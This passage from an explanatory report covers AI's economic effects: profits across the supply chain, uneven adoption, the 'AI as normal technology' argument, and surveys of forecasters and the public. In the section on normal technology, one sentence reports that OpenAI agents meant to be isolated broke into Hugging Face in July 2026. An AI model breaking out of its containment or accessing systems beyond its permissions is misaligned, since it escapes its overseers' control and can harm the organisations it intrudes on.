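Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which thin margins reduce inequality. In their scenario, four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue by 2045, together about 6% of a much larger world economy. Competition holds their profits to 1% of revenue, or $100 billion each, so nearly all the benefit goes to their customers. Goldstein and Salib admit that some other part of the supply chain might capture that benefit instead. Four quarters like Nvidia's latest would bring in $261 billion, more than twice the $100 billion each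 AI company earns in the scenario. They also leave open how companies with such thin margins would pay for training.

This affects what governments should regulate. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the AI supply chain are already monopolies or oligopolies. Their proposals include regulating AI companies like public utilities. Goldstein and Salib would leave model developers alone for now, because the chance of earning high profits for a few months gives them a reason to innovate. They agree that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated than models do. Given current profits, rules that covered only model developers would miss most of the rent.

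### Who uses AI

Use has spread much faster than ownership. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users by February 2026, just over three years after its release. But Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in poorer ones. The gap had widened slightly in six months, from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. The United States, home to most of the leading labs, ranked only 24th, at 28.3%, while the United Arab Emirates was at 64%. Microsoft bases these estimates largely on computer activity it can see, so they may miss people who use AI mainly on phones.

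Anthropic's Economic Index measures how much people in each country use Claude. In the September 2025 edition, use in Israel was seven times what would be expected from its working-age population. In India it was about a quarter of the expected level, and in Nigeria a fifth. A country with 1% more income per person had about 0.7% more use per person, so one twice as rich would have about 62% more. The January 2026 edition found that use per person was converging quickly across US states and might become equal within two to five years, but found no convergence between countries. Claude is popular with programmers and unavailable in some countries, including China, so its use is an imperfect guide to AI use in general.

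American workers with more education are much more likely to use AI, and better-paid workers are in occupations where AI can do more of the work. Barr points out that if AI mainly helps people do their jobs, workers without it will fall behind, but if it mainly replaces people, those workers will be safer. Heavy use of AI therefore doesn't always mean that a group is benefiting.

Large firms are well ahead of small ones in Eurostat's survey of European Union businesses with at least ten employees.

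| Employees | Used AI in 2024 | Used AI in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 49 | 11% | 17% |
| 50 to 249 | 21% | 30% |
| 250 or more | 41% | 55% |

AI use grew faster among small firms than large ones, by about half in a year compared with a third, but the gap in the share using it widened from 30 percentage points to 38. The survey counts a firm with one chatbot subscription the same as one that has automated a whole department. In the United States, the Census Bureau found that about 18% of businesses used AI at the end of 2025.

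Firms also hand whole tasks to AI more often than individuals do. In the September 2025 index, 77% of businesses' use of Claude through Anthropic's programming interface was of this kind, compared with about half of conversations in the chat app. If this continues, companies will mostly have AI do work for them, unlike individuals, who will mostly use it for help.

AI might help people start businesses by doing work, such as accounting and programming, that founders would otherwise have to hire someone to do. One sign is that more founders are working alone. Carta, which manages share records for start-ups, found that the proportion of new US start-ups on its platform with a single founder rose from 24% in 2019 to 36% in the first half of 2025. The rise in applications to start a business is weaker evidence, because most of it came before ChatGPT and many applicants never hire anyone. Americans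 filed about 3.5 million applications in 2019, 5.4 million in 2021 and 5.5 million in 2023. Better evidence would be a rising number of small firms that survive for several years and take customers from large ones.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades and that people will stay in control. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A better model can appear suddenly, but a hospital still has to test it, retrain staff, change procedures and work out who is liable for mistakes. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they had to change their layout and organization as well as their motors.

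Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They also doubt that competition favors firms with less human oversight and will force companies to give up control, because unreliable AI is bad for business. Cruise, a self-driving car company with a poor safety record, lost its permit and then closed its robotaxi service, while its more cautious rival Waymo expanded. This argument is strongest where failures are public, injure people and can be traced to one company, and weaker where the harm is slow or falls on someone other than the customer.

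Most economic data since then support their view of adoption. Productivity has grown at about its usual rate, most executives report no measurable effect from AI, and most European firms still do not use it. The price data also support their view. A fall of 71% a year should have removed cost as the main obstacle for many tasks, so the slow part is probably reorganizing work.

Other evidence has weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Hundreds of millions of people took up AI within three years, far faster than households took up electricity, although many use it only occasionally. Junior hiring has declined at firms that adopt AI, which suggests that employers can respond before they have reorganized everything. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from one another. Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that accidents would not happen, and one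 incident does not show that people are losing control of the economy. But it does show that even a leading developer, with more expertise in supervising AI than almost any ordinary business, can lose control of its systems for a time.

Slow adoption would not by itself keep economic power widely spread. "AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity as a normal technology, yet by 1932 eight holding companies controlled about three-quarters of the US private power industry. Households had cheap light, but a few financiers decided where the power lines went. Congress had to pass a law in 1935 to break up the holding companies.

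AI labs could also be the exception to slow adoption. They can test new models on their own code within hours, they need no regulator's approval to use AI in research, and their staff already know how to use it. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. If AI changes work at the labs within months but takes decades to change work elsewhere, the labs could gain a large lead before the rest of the economy had visibly changed.

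## What experts, forecasters and the public expect

Most economists expect workers' share of income to fall, but to stay far above zero even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. Staff at one leading AI company expect much faster progress than the public, which mostly expects business owners to get the benefits. Some of these differences are real disagreements, but others arise because researchers asked different questions.

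### What economists forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average.

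Respondents first gave the probability that each of three descriptions would best match AI's abilities at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. A quarter of them put the rapid scenario at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more.

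Respondents then forecast the economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid progress. The table gives median forecasts for 2050. "AI experts" are the people from AI companies and AI policy. Labor force participation is the share of adults who work or are looking for work.

| | Recent level | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid AI | AI experts, rapid AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
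| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Labor share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

The economists' median forecasts imply that output in 2050 would be about 25% larger if AI advances rapidly than in their overall forecast. Workers as a group would earn about 13% more, while all other income, which goes to owners, would be about 38% higher. The AI experts expect faster growth than the economists but a lower median household income, so they must expect less of the growth to reach ordinary households.

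The economists' median forecasts come with a lot of uncertainty. If AI advances rapidly, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth in 2050 would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for that scenario and found about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labor force. Tens of millions of people would then have stopped working or looking for work, though this would still fall short of economic irrelevance.

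Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and region made little difference, but such adjustments can't correct for people with strong views on AI being more willing to spend eight hours on the survey.

### When AI could outperform professionals

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a standing panel answered questions between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

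- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047. Because the dates assume AGI happens, an expert who gave exactly the median answers would put the overall chance of AGI at 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, rather than 25% and 50%.

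Human work would still be needed after this milestone is reached. The definition leaves out physical work, and an AI system that cost $300 an hour would meet its cost limit even if it replaced an accountant who charges $60. However, a system that outperformed professionals in all but one occupation would not qualify, so many people could lose their jobs before the forecast date.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) polled 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026 for *The AI expectations gap*, according to a Korean summary of their work, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now, but 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. On average, staff expected AI to be able to cover 75% of their own working time by then, while employed adults expected 28%. Over half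 of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers.

These answers are compatible with a median date of 2050 for AGI. AI may soon do most of an engineer's job at an AI company, as the engineer expects, but could still take decades to do every other office job, as the panel expects.

### How risk specialists rate concentration

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study with 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading one another's reasons. One of the 24 risks in the study was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", defined as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those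 that own or have access to powerful AI systems, and so increasing inequality.

For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Power centralization had the fourth-highest average severity, 3.47 out of 5, though the top five were nearly tied, between 3.44 and 3.49. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 18.0% if governments and organizations took no new measures, and 11% if they took practical, cost-effective ones. Power centralization was among the three greatest concerns of 23.5% of the experts, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

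The 18% refers to catastrophic harm, not specifically to people becoming economically irrelevant. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, more than a million deaths, or something comparable such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. A loss of $100 billion is about a third of 1% of annual US output, so one expert may have had an expensive monopoly in mind and another a permanent dictatorship. The definition of the risk also combines who controls AI with who benefits from it, so the rating does not show which worried the experts more.

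Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8% for the average answer. Individual answers varied much more, and the researchers report sharp disagreement over how likely catastrophe is, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as this one. They also warn that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry more than other experts.

The experts agreed more about who is exposed. They rated ordinary AI users as extremely vulnerable to power centralization, and the companies that supply computing power and data as among the least vulnerable to most AI risks.

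### Who the public thinks will benefit

Far more American workers expect AI to benefit mainly business owners than mainly workers. In June 2026 Ipsos surveyed 1,533 US adults in the workforce for Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026). 51% said that widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, while 6% said that most or all of the benefits would go to workers. About one in seven said nobody would benefit. Groundwork is an advocacy group that campaigns on economic inequality, so its choice of questions is worth checking, but the gap is too large for wording alone to explain.

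Americans tend to expect AI to speed up economic growth but not to create more jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an online poll of more than 7,300 US adults between October 1 and 26, 2026. People who agreed that AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 percentage points. On whether AI would create more jobs, those who disagreed led by 30.4 points. In an international survey by the Pew Research Center, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, making the United States the third most pessimistic country surveyed, according to *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (TechSpot, 2026).

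These polls ask only whether there will be fewer jobs, so someone who expects a small decline gives the same answer as someone who expects mass unemployment. When Korinek and colleagues put US adults' expectations about AI into their economic model, the median answers matched a scenario in which employment in cognitive work falls by 4% by 2030. Members of the public who took Karger's survey were slightly more optimistic than the economists, with a median forecast of 60% labor force participation in 2050.

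People are also less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In the Ipsos poll, two-thirds of workers expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers, but only 10% of those earning under $50,000, and 5% of high earners, expected AI to replace their own job. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that employees expected AI to raise employment at their own firms by 0.5% over three years, while executives, who make the hiring decisions, expected a cut of 0.7%.

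An Anthropic poll of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 found that people with postgraduate degrees were almost 10 points more likely to worry about job loss from AI than people with a high school education or less. Among those who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried, compared with 70% of those who never used it. Using AI may reassure people, or people who fear AI may avoid it.

Polls are poor evidence of how many people have already lost work to AI. In a survey of young adults that Berkowitz cites, more than a quarter said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. If each respondent would hear of any job loss among 20 people, a loss rate of 1.5% would be enough to produce that result. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) puts the share of workers affected at about 3%, but its figure comes from a poll of employed adults, which excludes anyone who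 lost a job and has not found another.

Polls are much better evidence of what people want governments to do than of what will happen. Karger and colleagues found that 57.1% of the public, but only 13.7% of economists, would support guaranteeing everyone a federally funded job. The public was also more likely to support a basic income of $1,000 a month funded by a 15% sales tax (47.9%, compared with 37.4% of economists). If AI does shift income to owners, these opinions will partly determine how much of it governments redistribute, though people may change their minds once they have to pay the tax.

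### Why the answers differ

Forecasts of AI's capabilities are usually much bolder than forecasts of its economic effects. Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet forecast economic growth of only 2.5% a year. The reason they gave most often was slow adoption, as with electricity and personal computers.

The public's forecasts also depend on how researchers ask for them. In Karger's survey, the median member of the public expected growth of 2.4% a year up to 2030. Sacher and colleagues instead put people's expectations about AI into Anthropic's economic model. The implied growth rate for 2030 was 5.4% for the median US adult and 17.1% for the median employee, according to the Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. The periods and samples differ, but people may also allow for delays when they forecast growth and ignore those delays when they estimate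 what AI could do in their own job.

Researchers give different explanations for why forecasts diverge. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists differ mainly over what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how soon it will arrive. Sacher and colleagues found that Anthropic staff and US adults linked AI doing more of their own work to higher unemployment in much the same way, but differed over how capable AI would become and how much time it would save. Both findings can be right, because economists can agree broadly about the technology and still use different economic models. Lab staff and the public may share a rough idea of how automation causes unemployment but have very different experiences of AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the US adults said it cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less.

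Anthropic's staff also have a financial interest in AI's success, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company. The survey cannot separate these influences from the knowledge staff gain by working with the newest models. Comparing staff with equally heavy AI users at companies that don't sell AI would help. Opinions among AI experts in general also vary by type of employer. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of AI experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

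The date of a poll matters too, because opinions are changing. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

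### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that results on a difficult programming test also exceeded most of the panel's short-term forecasts.

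AI also reached a milestone in mathematics much sooner than experts' forecasts implied. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. A year later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). A computer can check every step of the proof, and specialists in such checks certified it the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At a constant yearly chance, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year, so success within about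 a year would have looked unlikely.

Even forecasts a few months ahead have been too cautious. In spring 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. By May 8, before the survey had closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

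Forecasters and journalists tend to publicize surprising results, so these cases do not show how often forecasts of AI progress are wrong. But in every case progress came sooner than forecast, which is a good reason to expect the surveyed milestones to arrive earlier than the median estimates. Every survey described here also ended before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Predictions of rapid economic disruption have less support so far. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though his deadline is still years away. The economists may also prove too cautious about the labor share. Their median forecast was a fall of about 1.2 percentage points between 2025 and 2030. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measure fell by about that much in the year to the third quarter of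 2026, but inflation explains much of that drop, and the two sets of figures start from different levels.

Economists' survey answers imply only a moderate change in who gets the income, even if AI improves faster than they expect. Their median forecast for labor's share of income in 2050 is 50%, or 45% if they assume rapid AI progress. For the share to fall near zero, as in Restrepo's model, they would have to be wrong about AI's economic effects as well as its pace of progress. Nobody has a record of forecasting those effects, because no economy has experienced them.
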